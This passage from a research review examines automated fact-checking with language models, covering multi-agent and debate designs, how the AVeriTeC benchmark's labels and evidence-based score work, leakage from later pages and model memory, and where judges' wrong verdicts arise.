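Kim and colleagues report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and an orchestrator with workers 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the agents give.

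The difference in wrong answers is far smaller. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Agents with an orchestrator failed on 53.7%. The amplification figure didn't predict success once the formula included the other measures of coordination.

An orchestrator can still catch mistakes that the other agents would miss. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents overlooked something already established, such as a name or a relationship. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. For example, when agents build a table of directors, an orchestrator that reads all the reports could notice that two workers had listed the same person under different spellings.

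### Debate as a way to check claims

In a debate, agents try to find the weaknesses in each other's arguments. CARP, the fact-checking system in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026), does this with two teams. It first splits the claim into parts, retrieves evidence from a store of Wikipedia articles and plans the order of checking. One team then looks for evidence that supports the claim and the other for evidence against it. Each team reads the other's statements and can change its position, but must explain why. Finally, a neutral moderator reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

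Lo and colleagues argue that agents built on the same model can reinforce each other's mistakes because they share training. CARP therefore mixes models within each team. On claims that require two to four articles to check, and on a second Wikipedia-based dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher in macro-F1 than the better of the two alone. The researchers ran each test only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

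Removing the debate from a version built on two small open models lowered the score by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the step that rewrites each part of the claim to make sense on its own lowered it more in every test, by 2.7 to 5.2 points. The full system also needs a lot of computation, with about 46 model calls, 210,000 tokens and at least two minutes for a claim that requires three articles.

When the system had no evidence to search, GPT-4o and Claude together scored about three to four points below GPT-4o alone, and the moderator tended to answer "refuted" when the models disagreed. CARP has no "not enough evidence" label and counts unproven claims as refuted, so it would probably get the claim about Kenya's first nationwide curfew wrong under AVeriTeC's rules.

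Another way to make debaters differ is to give them different evidence. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one agent argues from retrieved documents and another from search engine results. If they still disagree in the last round, a judge reads the debate along with scores for how faithful each agent was to its evidence and how relevant its answers were. The judge can answer "not enough evidence".

If a team's agents share both a model and a history, a single agent may be enough. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, put the instructions of three or four agents into a single model call. Token use fell by 54% on average, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points. The tests covered school maths, programming and question answering, without live web search. Li argues that this can't work for debaters with opposing goals, agents that sample answers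 independently, or agents with private information or different models. But a fact-checking system that passes a claim through a fixed sequence of roles on one model is a good candidate for merging into a single agent.

### How teams fail

Kim and colleagues draw on an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 kinds in three groups: poorly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results.

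Anthropic's early research agents had problems of the first two kinds. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, and subagents distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The system uses one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four subagents for a direct comparison.

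Weak checking is harder to spot. If a worker reports the wrong year that Lind joined Acme's board and the orchestrator sees only the report, the mistake goes into the table unless something checks the year against the source page.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates that ended with the wrong answer, mostly on question answering, finance, medicine and programming. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from a mistake. This is true almost by definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has left some mistake uncorrected.

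Their comparison of failed debates with 500 that ended correctly is more useful. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. But the agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Agents that were right but in the minority were overruled in 13.5% of debates and changed the group's answer in 5.8%.

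This could easily happen in fact-checking. Suppose two of three agents have read copies of Alder's press release and the third has found the accounts from 2019. If the agents decide by vote, the press release wins, even though both copies come from the same source.

Pitre and colleagues found that access to evidence mattered more than team size. On questions that require several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Teams built on one model communicated better than mixed teams but had more trouble correcting mistakes. The researchers suggest that agents built on the same model share blind spots. The study used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, which are weaker than today's leading systems, and its agents debated answers instead of dividing up a web search.

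### Which parts of the work suit a team

Teams are best suited to collecting table rows from many websites. Seventy boards require seventy separate searches, and the pages may not fit in one agent's context. More agents can also find more of the missing entries, as they did in SearchOS. The agents need an orchestrator or a shared record to avoid repeating searches. Some claims can be divided in the same way. For example, to check whether Alder's bus spending grew more than any other city's in its region, a team could have each agent find one city's accounts.

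A single agent is better for a claim like "The founder of Acme was born in France", because each search depends on the answer to the one before and extra agents would have to wait or guess. It is also enough for simple claims that need only a few searches.

The verdict should usually come from one judge that reads the original passages. Workers' summaries can leave out a decisive footnote, and by the data processing inequality, agents that have only the summaries cannot recover it through discussion. If a claim is important enough to justify a second opinion, the best choice is an agent with different evidence, or perhaps one built on a different model. There is less reason to run more rounds of debate between copies of the same model with the same pages.

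Checking citations is easy to hand to a separate agent, because that agent needs only the cited page and the value or sentence attributed to it. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent matches claims to sources after the research is finished.

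## How accurate are these fact-checkers, and what do the scores measure?

Many of the accuracy figures so far come from AVeriTeC, and their meaning depends on how people chose its labels and how the scoring works.

### How AVeriTeC got its labels

Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed duplicates and dead links. One annotator then extracted the claim from each article and added any missing context, since nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without a country and a date. A second annotator wrote questions about the claim, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, and also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps. If they differed again, the researchers dropped the claim.

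The final dataset has 4,568 claims, with about 2.6 questions each. One claim is that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. The answers to its questions give emissions of 7,371 million tonnes for 2007 and 6,472 million for 2017, and an estimated rise of 3.4% in 2018. Its label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The researchers saved the pages they used to the Internet Archive.

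To test AVeriTeC's labels, a second group of annotators redid 100 claims. Their agreement with the first group was κ = 0.619, where 0 is what random choice would give and 1 is perfect. With four labels, κ = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), where *p* is the share of claims given the same verdict, so a person who repeated the work would match AVeriTeC's label only about 71% of the time. AVeriTeC also dropped the claims on which annotators kept disagreeing, which probably made the test easier than real fact-checking.

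### The score, worked for five claims

The AVeriTeC score gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found the right evidence:

AVeriTeC score = (1/N) × Σ [verdict is correct] × [evidence recall > t]

*N* is the number of claims, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. In the current version, a language model splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks which of them the system's evidence supports:

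evidence recall = reference facts that the system's evidence supports / all reference facts

The threshold *t* is 0.5. Extra evidence costs nothing, but only a system's first ten questions and answers count. Here are five invented claims:

| Claim | Reference facts | Facts found | Recall | Verdict correct? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | yes | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | no | 0 |
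| C | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | yes | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | yes | 0 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | yes | 1 |

The accuracy is 80%, but the score is only 2/5, or 0.40. Claim D earns nothing because its recall has to be above 0.5.

The verdict on claim C might be a lucky guess, or the system might have found different evidence that was just as good. Two people checking a claim about drinking in South Africa, for example, could reasonably use its rank (ninth of 53 African countries) or its average consumption (7.1 litres a person). A correct verdict earns no credit in either case, so a score of 0.33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the verdicts were wrong. In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) report that their system had 69.2% accuracy on the practice claims and a score of 0.27 on the test. The two sets of claims were different, but the evidence requirement probably explains most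 of the gap.

### The 2025 contest and the change of metric

The 2025 AVeriTeC contest, or shared task, allowed only models that anyone can download, running on one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and taking an average of a minute or less per claim (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Systems searched an evidence store and had no access to the live web. The test had 1,000 claims from 2024.

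Seven teams' systems ran successfully. The table shows their scores under the new evidence metric and the older one:

| Team | New score | Older score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.33 | 0.41 | 54 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.25 | 0.16 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 | 19 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Checkmate | 0.20 | 0.38 | 23 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.50 | 34 |
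| OldJoe | 0.15 | not given | 49 |

Under the older metric, the baseline would have come first and the winner fifth. That metric paired the system's questions and answers with the reference ones to maximize the total overlap in wording, then divided the total by the number of reference pairs. A claim needed an evidence score of at least 0.25 to pass. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared two sets of human annotations this way, the average was 0.22, so annotators doing the task properly would often have failed.

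In the 2024 contest, the older evidence scores barely correlated with human ratings. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), from the winning team, point out in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* that a system could also raise its score by submitting the same evidence twice. The baseline may have done well partly because it was a smaller version of HerO, the runner-up in the 2024 contest, whose developers had worked with the older metric. Scores from the two contests aren't comparable, because the 2024 winner's 63%, reported in Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues' *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), came from the older metric, and that contest had no such limits on hardware.

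The new metric is better but still rough. Members of the competing teams and two volunteers rated 198 samples of evidence by how much of the reference evidence each one covered, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the automatic scores. The winner also had the highest average human rating, 3.6 out of 5, and three teams tied for second at 2.9. But one piece of evidence received a high automatic score even though its numbers contradicted the reference, apparently because the wording was similar.

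Ullrich and Drchal credit their win mainly to giving the model more text than the baseline, which works with single sentences. Their system uses the claim itself as the search query, picks ten passages and passes them to a 14-billion-parameter model with the surrounding text, about 33 pages in all.

Such a simple search might not work as well on the open web. The organisers built the store partly by searching for the human annotators' questions and answers, and then added the reference pages. When they tested 20 claims, searching Google for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while the full set of queries used to build the store found it for 19. The contest therefore measures how well a system picks evidence from a collection that almost certainly contains it.

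### The two labels that systems rarely get right

No system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.10 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The winner scored 0.10 on the first label and 0.06 on the second. The averages across teams were 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.28 for refuted claims and 0.22 for supported ones. Only 42 of the 1,000 claims were labelled "not enough evidence" and 17 "conflicting evidence", so the winner's 0.06 corresponds to a single claim.

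Some teams left these labels out. This was a sensible way to win, because 71.9% of the test claims were refuted, but it would be a bad design for a public tool. The human raters also gave their own verdicts from each system's evidence. In 70% of the cases where they thought the evidence was insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted".

The "conflicting" label is also hard to apply consistently, because it covers two situations. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found that every model tested had an F1 below 0.18 on this label. Numerical claims were another weak point in the contest, where the winner scored 0.17 on them and 0.40 on claims about events.

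### Claims that come with images

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which used 1,297 claims that combine text and images. Teams could use any model, including commercial ones, and search the web, the evidence store or both. The store included pages found by reverse image search.

The score works in nearly the same way. If a piece of reference evidence includes an image, a model also rates how similar the system's image is on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. The threshold for evidence recall is 0.3 instead of 0.5, so these scores can't be compared with those from 2025. The test had 352 claims, of which 21 lacked evidence and seven had conflicting evidence:

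| Team | Main model | Score | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fv | not given | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

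The top two teams were three claims apart. Commercial models took the first three places, but they did poorly at recognising when a claim lacked evidence. The weakest system overall did best on these claims, identifying four of the 21.

HUMANE succeeded partly because its team reloaded the store's pages with an automated browser. Many entries had been empty or held only menus and cookie notices. Reloading the pages gave the team 24.4% more text about the claims' wording and 15.7% more about their images.

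The evidence metric is weaker here than it was for text. Its correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For HUMANE's evidence, the metric's correlation with human ratings was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text. The reference evidence sometimes included the image, but the raters often thought it unnecessary. Human ratings still ranked the teams in largely the same order as the metric did.

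### Leakage through web pages and through memory

V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) explain in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* that evidence can reveal a test's answers if it includes a published fact-check of the claim or pages that appeared after the claim. For QuanTemp++, their collection of numerical claims, they removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and set the search engine to return only pages from before the claim's date.

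AVeriTeC's annotators could not use the fact-checking article behind the claim. They were also supposed to exclude pages published after the claim, but some could still get through because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. When the claim's date was unknown, annotators used the fact-checking article's date as the cutoff, which could be days later. About 6% of the answers in the practice set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim.

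Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date AVeriTeC's evidence from the pages themselves. They found a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 18.8% of those were later than the claim. A model given only evidence they could date to before the claim got 78.2% of the supported and refuted claims right, compared with 84.4% when given all the evidence. They attribute 3.1 points of the 6.2-point difference to hindsight. The rest reflects how little evidence remained after they dropped every page they couldn't date. On QuanTemp++, where only 4.1% of the evidence was later than the claim, the difference was negligible.

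Lu and Setiawan also looked at a problem that filtering pages can't fix. The model may have learned in training whether a claim is true. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders and asked again. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of supported claims the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. With the names replaced, the model did no better than always answering "refuted".

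This test doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because a claim without names can be impossible to judge by any method. For example, in "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19", the masking program replaced the disease with a placeholder for a person. Lu and Setiawan's best evidence that memory matters is that the results of an older model, trained before the outcomes were known, moved in the opposite direction.

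Testing a model on claims newer than its training data helps show whether it relies on memory. The image contest had 22 claims from after January 2025, when the training data for HUMANE's model ended, and 330 from before. HUMANE scored 0.73 on the newer claims and 0.53 on the older ones. This suggests that its score didn't depend on memory, though 22 claims is a very small sample.

### What blocking costs in realism

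Blocking fact-checking sites tests whether a system can check a claim that nobody has checked before. But many claims on social media are repeats, and for those a system is most useful when it finds the existing fact-check. Professionals also use existing fact-checks, and 7.8% of the claims in the 2025 test came from articles whose writers had relied on another fact-checker's work. A tool that ignored such work would be worse for its users, even if its score better reflected its ability to check new claims.

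The date filter has a similar drawback. It suits a newsroom that checks a claim on the day someone makes it, but a reader who asks about a claim from 2020 should get an answer that uses everything learned since. For example, Facebook removed posts saying that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021 as that hypothesis attracted serious attention. Tests with and without the filter measure performance on different jobs, so it would help if developers reported both.

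### Models with live search

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta and colleagues ran several systems on AVeriTeC's 500 practice claims in 2025 and measured plain accuracy, with no credit or penalty for evidence:

| System | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 53.2% |
| Always answering "refuted" | none | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool | live web, no date limit | 74.6% |
| ClaimCheck, on the small model Qwen3-4B | live web, only pages from before the claim | 76.4% |

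GPT-4o often retrieved the fact-checks that the claims came from, yet it did no better than ClaimCheck. One reason may be that AVeriTeC's labels sometimes differ from the professionals' verdicts, so a copied verdict can be marked wrong. The more recent GPT-5.4, also with live search and no filters, scored 77.0% in the 2026 *OpenFC* tests.

The margin of error on 500 claims is nearly four points either way, so none of these searching systems is clearly ahead of the others. Their scores are also close to 71%, the rate at which two groups of human annotators agreed, so AVeriTeC's labels are a poor guide to small differences between good systems. Stronger models have come out since, but a higher score on these labels would be hard to interpret.

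### Who decides which label is right?

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, argue that a label means little unless the test also records its reference time, how important the claim is to the question, and which sources count as evidence. The reference time matters because a statement about who runs a company can be true in January and false in June.

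Their own test, published in October 2026, has 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Three annotators judged each claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. They could use only 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies.

Niwa and colleagues gave the models pages instead of letting them search. The table gives the macro-F1 on three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information):

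| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| The deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| A long extract from the page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46 to 0.62 |

The models score almost the same when they are given the right passage, but differ much more when they have to find it among several pages, which is closer to what an agent does. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details (67% versus 77% for Sonnet 5). The overall accuracy doesn't show this gap because most of the claims were side details.

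Telling the models the reference time made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5, but dates may still matter for setting the labels, since the answers to 46% of the questions can change. The list of approved sources is harder to justify as a general rule. It makes labels reproducible, but official sources can all be wrong at the same time, and a date on the label would only show when they were wrong.

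The test also handles disagreement differently from AVeriTeC. If one annotator finds evidence and two don't, the label is based on that annotator's finding. This is reasonable because annotators miss evidence, but it lets one person's misreading decide the label.

Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level expertise to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and four-fifths of these hidden claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

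The researchers then changed the specialists' job from writing labels to settling disputes. When an AI checker disagreed with an existing label, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist compared the checker's argument with the one supporting the label. The researchers made any corrections to the test before scoring the checker. After four rounds, the specialists were 90.9% accurate on the hidden claims.

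Huang and colleagues propose running tests this way permanently, with numbered versions so that each score refers to a known set of labels. The method finds a wrong label only when some checker disputes it. A mistake shared by the specialists and all the checkers would stay in the test, and a later system that judged the claim correctly would lose a point unless it persuaded the person settling the dispute.

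## When a verdict is wrong, where did the error arise?

An accuracy score counts wrong verdicts but doesn't show what caused them. Sometimes the benchmark's label is wrong. Otherwise, the system may have failed to find the evidence, or the judge may have misread the evidence it was given. Many systems also apply rules to check the judge's verdict afterwards, and a rule can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. More searching can fix only the errors caused by missing evidence.

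Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Their system found the Wikipedia sentence that says the holiday honours those contributions. The judge reasoned that the claim was false and marked the sentence as evidence against it, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, a rule changed the answer to "not enough evidence", when the correct label was "refuted". The search had already found the evidence needed, so a second search would not have corrected the verdict.

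### The same claims with an easy search and a hard one

To separate these errors, Pavlíček and colleagues took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a successor with claims written to fool fact-checking programs) and 100 from AVeriTeC. One small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, wrote the follow-up queries and judged the claims. The researchers checked each claim once against each of two kinds of evidence store.

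The small stores held almost nothing except reference evidence. The FEVER store had 46 passages for all the claims together, the FEVER 2.0 store had 52, and the store for each AVeriTeC claim had only the questions and answers its annotators wrote. Nearly any search of such a store succeeds, so most of the remaining errors must come from later stages. The full collections were all of Wikipedia, cut into 20.8 million passages, and an average of about 550,000 passages from archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

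### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

With the small stores, one search gave the judge the complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had all the evidence the annotators considered necessary.

The most common mistake was abstaining. The system answered "not enough evidence" on 34 claims whose label was "supported" or "refuted", and for 33 of them the judge had the complete evidence. In 15 of those 33 cases the judge itself abstained. In the other 18 it gave a different verdict, and a rule changed it to "not enough evidence".

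In many of its own abstentions, the judge seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For example, it didn't accept a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site or an edited image. The annotators labeled these claims "refuted", but the judge objected that the passages didn't address the event itself. In another case, it didn't divide one number by another to check a percentage. Claude proposed these categories and no human validated them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

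### What the rules did

The rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict it can't support with a passage. One requires at least one passage that the judge marked as agreeing with its verdict. Another requires a "conflicting" verdict when there are passages on both sides, and forbids it otherwise. A third makes a second model call when it finds words such as "said" or "declared", to check whether the passages establish who said what and when. A fourth, which was never triggered here, requires the evidence to cover the whole claim before a "supported" verdict. Any verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough evidence".

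| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage agrees with the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Passages on both sides of a conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The last rule caused most of the errors, partly because of how it was triggered. The word "declared" triggered it on a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, and it then threw out a correct refutation. It was also triggered on the claim that 35% of revenue goes to states in Nigeria, because the program mistook "states" for a verb.

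On the Wikipedia claims, the rules made almost no difference to accuracy. On AVeriTeC, they cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than the system would have got by always answering "refuted". If only the verdicts from after the rules had been recorded, the judge would have appeared to abstain too often.

The rule that caught the Labor Day contradiction could only respond by abstaining. Five of the 18 overturned verdicts had the same kind of contradiction, and in all five the judge's own marks on the passages supported the correct label. A better rule would have taken the verdict from those marks.

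### Ten judges with the same passages

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a better model would avoid these mistakes by giving identical passages to ten judges from eight model families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Every judge abstained on some of the 215 claims labeled "supported" or "refuted", with counts ranging from 17 to 82. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main experiment abstained on the fewest, and the 27- and 122-billion-parameter models from the same family abstained on 37 and 28.

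The judges also abstained on many of the same claims. Twenty-six claims had abstentions from at least seven judges, and 76 had none. Nobody checked whether these passages contained the complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

Across the ten judges, the rules turned 57 correct verdicts wrong and 22 wrong verdicts correct. For individual judges, the net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen, so the effect of a rule depends on the model it checks. The Labor Day contradiction appeared 27 times, in eight of the ten judges, and the marks on the passages gave the right label in 19 of those cases.

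### Judges that take a side when they shouldn't

Judges also make the opposite mistake, picking a side when the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models the complete annotated evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims labeled "conflicting evidence". The instructions described this label in detail, included three examples of it and forbade the models to pick a side. A panel of three judges still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models judging alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%.

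One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many readers would agree with the panel, and nobody has independently confirmed AVeriTeC's labels for this class, so the rates depend on debatable cases.

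Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. Two judges gave answers reliable enough to use, and they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. More searching can't fix this mistake, because the judges already had evidence for both sides. Telling judges to be more decisive is a poor way to reduce excessive abstention, since it would probably make them pick a side more often when the evidence conflicts. The judges took sides about as often on claims that lacked evidence.

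### What changed with the full collections

When Pavlíček and colleagues searched the full collections instead, the accuracy of a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The causes differed between Wikipedia and the web.

Among the Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the system got 101 of 128 right with both kinds of store. Nearly all the loss was on claims labeled "not enough information", where it went from 49 correct out of 65 with the small stores to 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small stores often contained nothing about the subject of such a claim, so abstaining was easy. All of Wikipedia contains plenty of related pages, and after reading them the judge usually supported or rejected the claim. Nobody checked whether those verdicts were reasonable, and some may be borderline cases like the claim "Shakira is Canadian".

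On AVeriTeC, the search was a bigger problem. All the pages the annotators cited reached the judge for only six of 99 claims. For 60 claims, at least one cited page was missing from the collection. The researchers matched pages by web address, so a copy stored under another address would have counted as missing. Even for the 39 claims with every page in the collection, accuracy fell from 67% to 33%.

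Here is where the errors on claims with evidence arose, for all three datasets together:

| Errors of a single search | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Reply failed for technical reasons | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

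The two columns aren't strictly comparable. For AVeriTeC, "complete evidence" in the small stores means the annotators' answers, but in the full collections it means only some passage from each cited page, and that passage might not be the relevant one.

### More searching cost more and recovered little

The four controllers that can search again had little to find in the small stores, but the full collections gave them a real opportunity. The table gives accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order, and the number of model calls per claim with the full collections:

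| Controller | Small stores | Full collections | Calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 / 74.2 / 65.0 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 36.0 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81.0 / 68.8 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 55.9 / 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 / 69.9 / 64.0 | 63.0 / 57.0 / 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Free agent | 80.0 / 66.7 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 51.6 / 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 / 51.6 / 45.0 | not run | 7.9 to 9.8 (small stores) |

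The dependency controller was clearly worse. It often replied in the wrong format at some step, and the study counted the result as wrong even when the judge still gave a verdict. A larger model might plan and format more reliably.

None of the others recovered more than a fraction of the lost accuracy. The ledger changed what the judge read for about four claims in five, but it corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. The free agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the best sign that extra searching might help when evidence is hard to find, but it could easily be due to chance. On the Wikipedia claims, the agent passed the complete evidence to the judge less often than a single search did, partly because it left out some of the evidence it had found.

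Differences of a few points are hard to interpret because the system sometimes gave different verdicts when rerun. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search on the full collections a second time, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, although the judge had received identical input for all but one claim. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. In a later run designed to reduce this variation, the gate scored one to four points higher than the single search, and the ledger and agent still had no clear advantage.

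All 293 claims had also been used during development, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers tested the agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. It scored 54.2%, against 55.7% for a single search, and used almost nine times as many model calls. They did not run a second test for AVeriTeC, and no part of the study searched the live web. Only one small model controlled the agent, so the results don't rule out gains from stronger agents.

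### Poor evidence can be worse than none

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reaches a different conclusion, that finding evidence is the main bottleneck. In the test described earlier, where a second round of searching helped on AVeriTeC but not on climate claims, the model was Claude Opus 4.8. It also judged the same claims with no evidence at all:

| What the model received | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Climate claims (55 claims) |
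|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Results of one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Results of one or two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Reference evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model lost 27 correct verdicts out of 63 because of the search results. With the reference evidence, it got only four more verdicts right than when it judged the claim alone, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion.

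The paper attributes the errors to the search, which was certainly weak. It matched words in a fixed collection and passed on three results, whereas systems with live search have scored around 75% on AVeriTeC. But the instructions also matter. The model was told to answer "not enough evidence" if the evidence was insufficient, so many of the lost verdicts may have been sensible abstentions after a bad search. The model probably relied heavily on memory to score 81.0% without evidence, since the claims are years older than the model.

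The paper's larger experiment used four sets of claims and included smaller models, simple programs and two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC contest. Replacing the search results with reference evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points on every set. The effect of searching varied far more. Compared with judging the claim alone, searching raised the smaller Llama's accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 on the climate claims. Those claims came from social media and the evidence came from scientific abstracts, so they shared few words.

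Rankings also changed between datasets. SANCTUARY, one of the contest systems, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on scientific claims and 0.31 on the climate claims. It got 37% of the climate claims right, and the contest's winner got 40%. A simple program that looked only at the words in the claim got 60%. That program had been trained on claims from the same dataset, so it had probably learned which wording went with which label.

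When two Claude models reviewed 40 wrong verdicts, both classed 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable cases rather than system errors, though they agreed with each other only moderately. The paper treats gaps below about five points as noise.

### Taking the evidence away

If a model can score 81% without evidence, a correct verdict doesn't show that it used the evidence it cites. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model used its evidence by removing the evidence and asking the model again.

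The model receives a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and repeat the question, up to four times. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. But a model might keep labeling "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported and cite an unrelated sentence, because it learned about the band in training.

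The main measure is the relative loss of accuracy after the first deletion:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / accuracy before it)

If a model gets 80 of 100 claims right at first and still gives the original label for 36 after the deletion, its sensitivity is 1 − 36/80, or 0.55. Higher is better. These are the results on FEVER, with the last column worked out from the other two:

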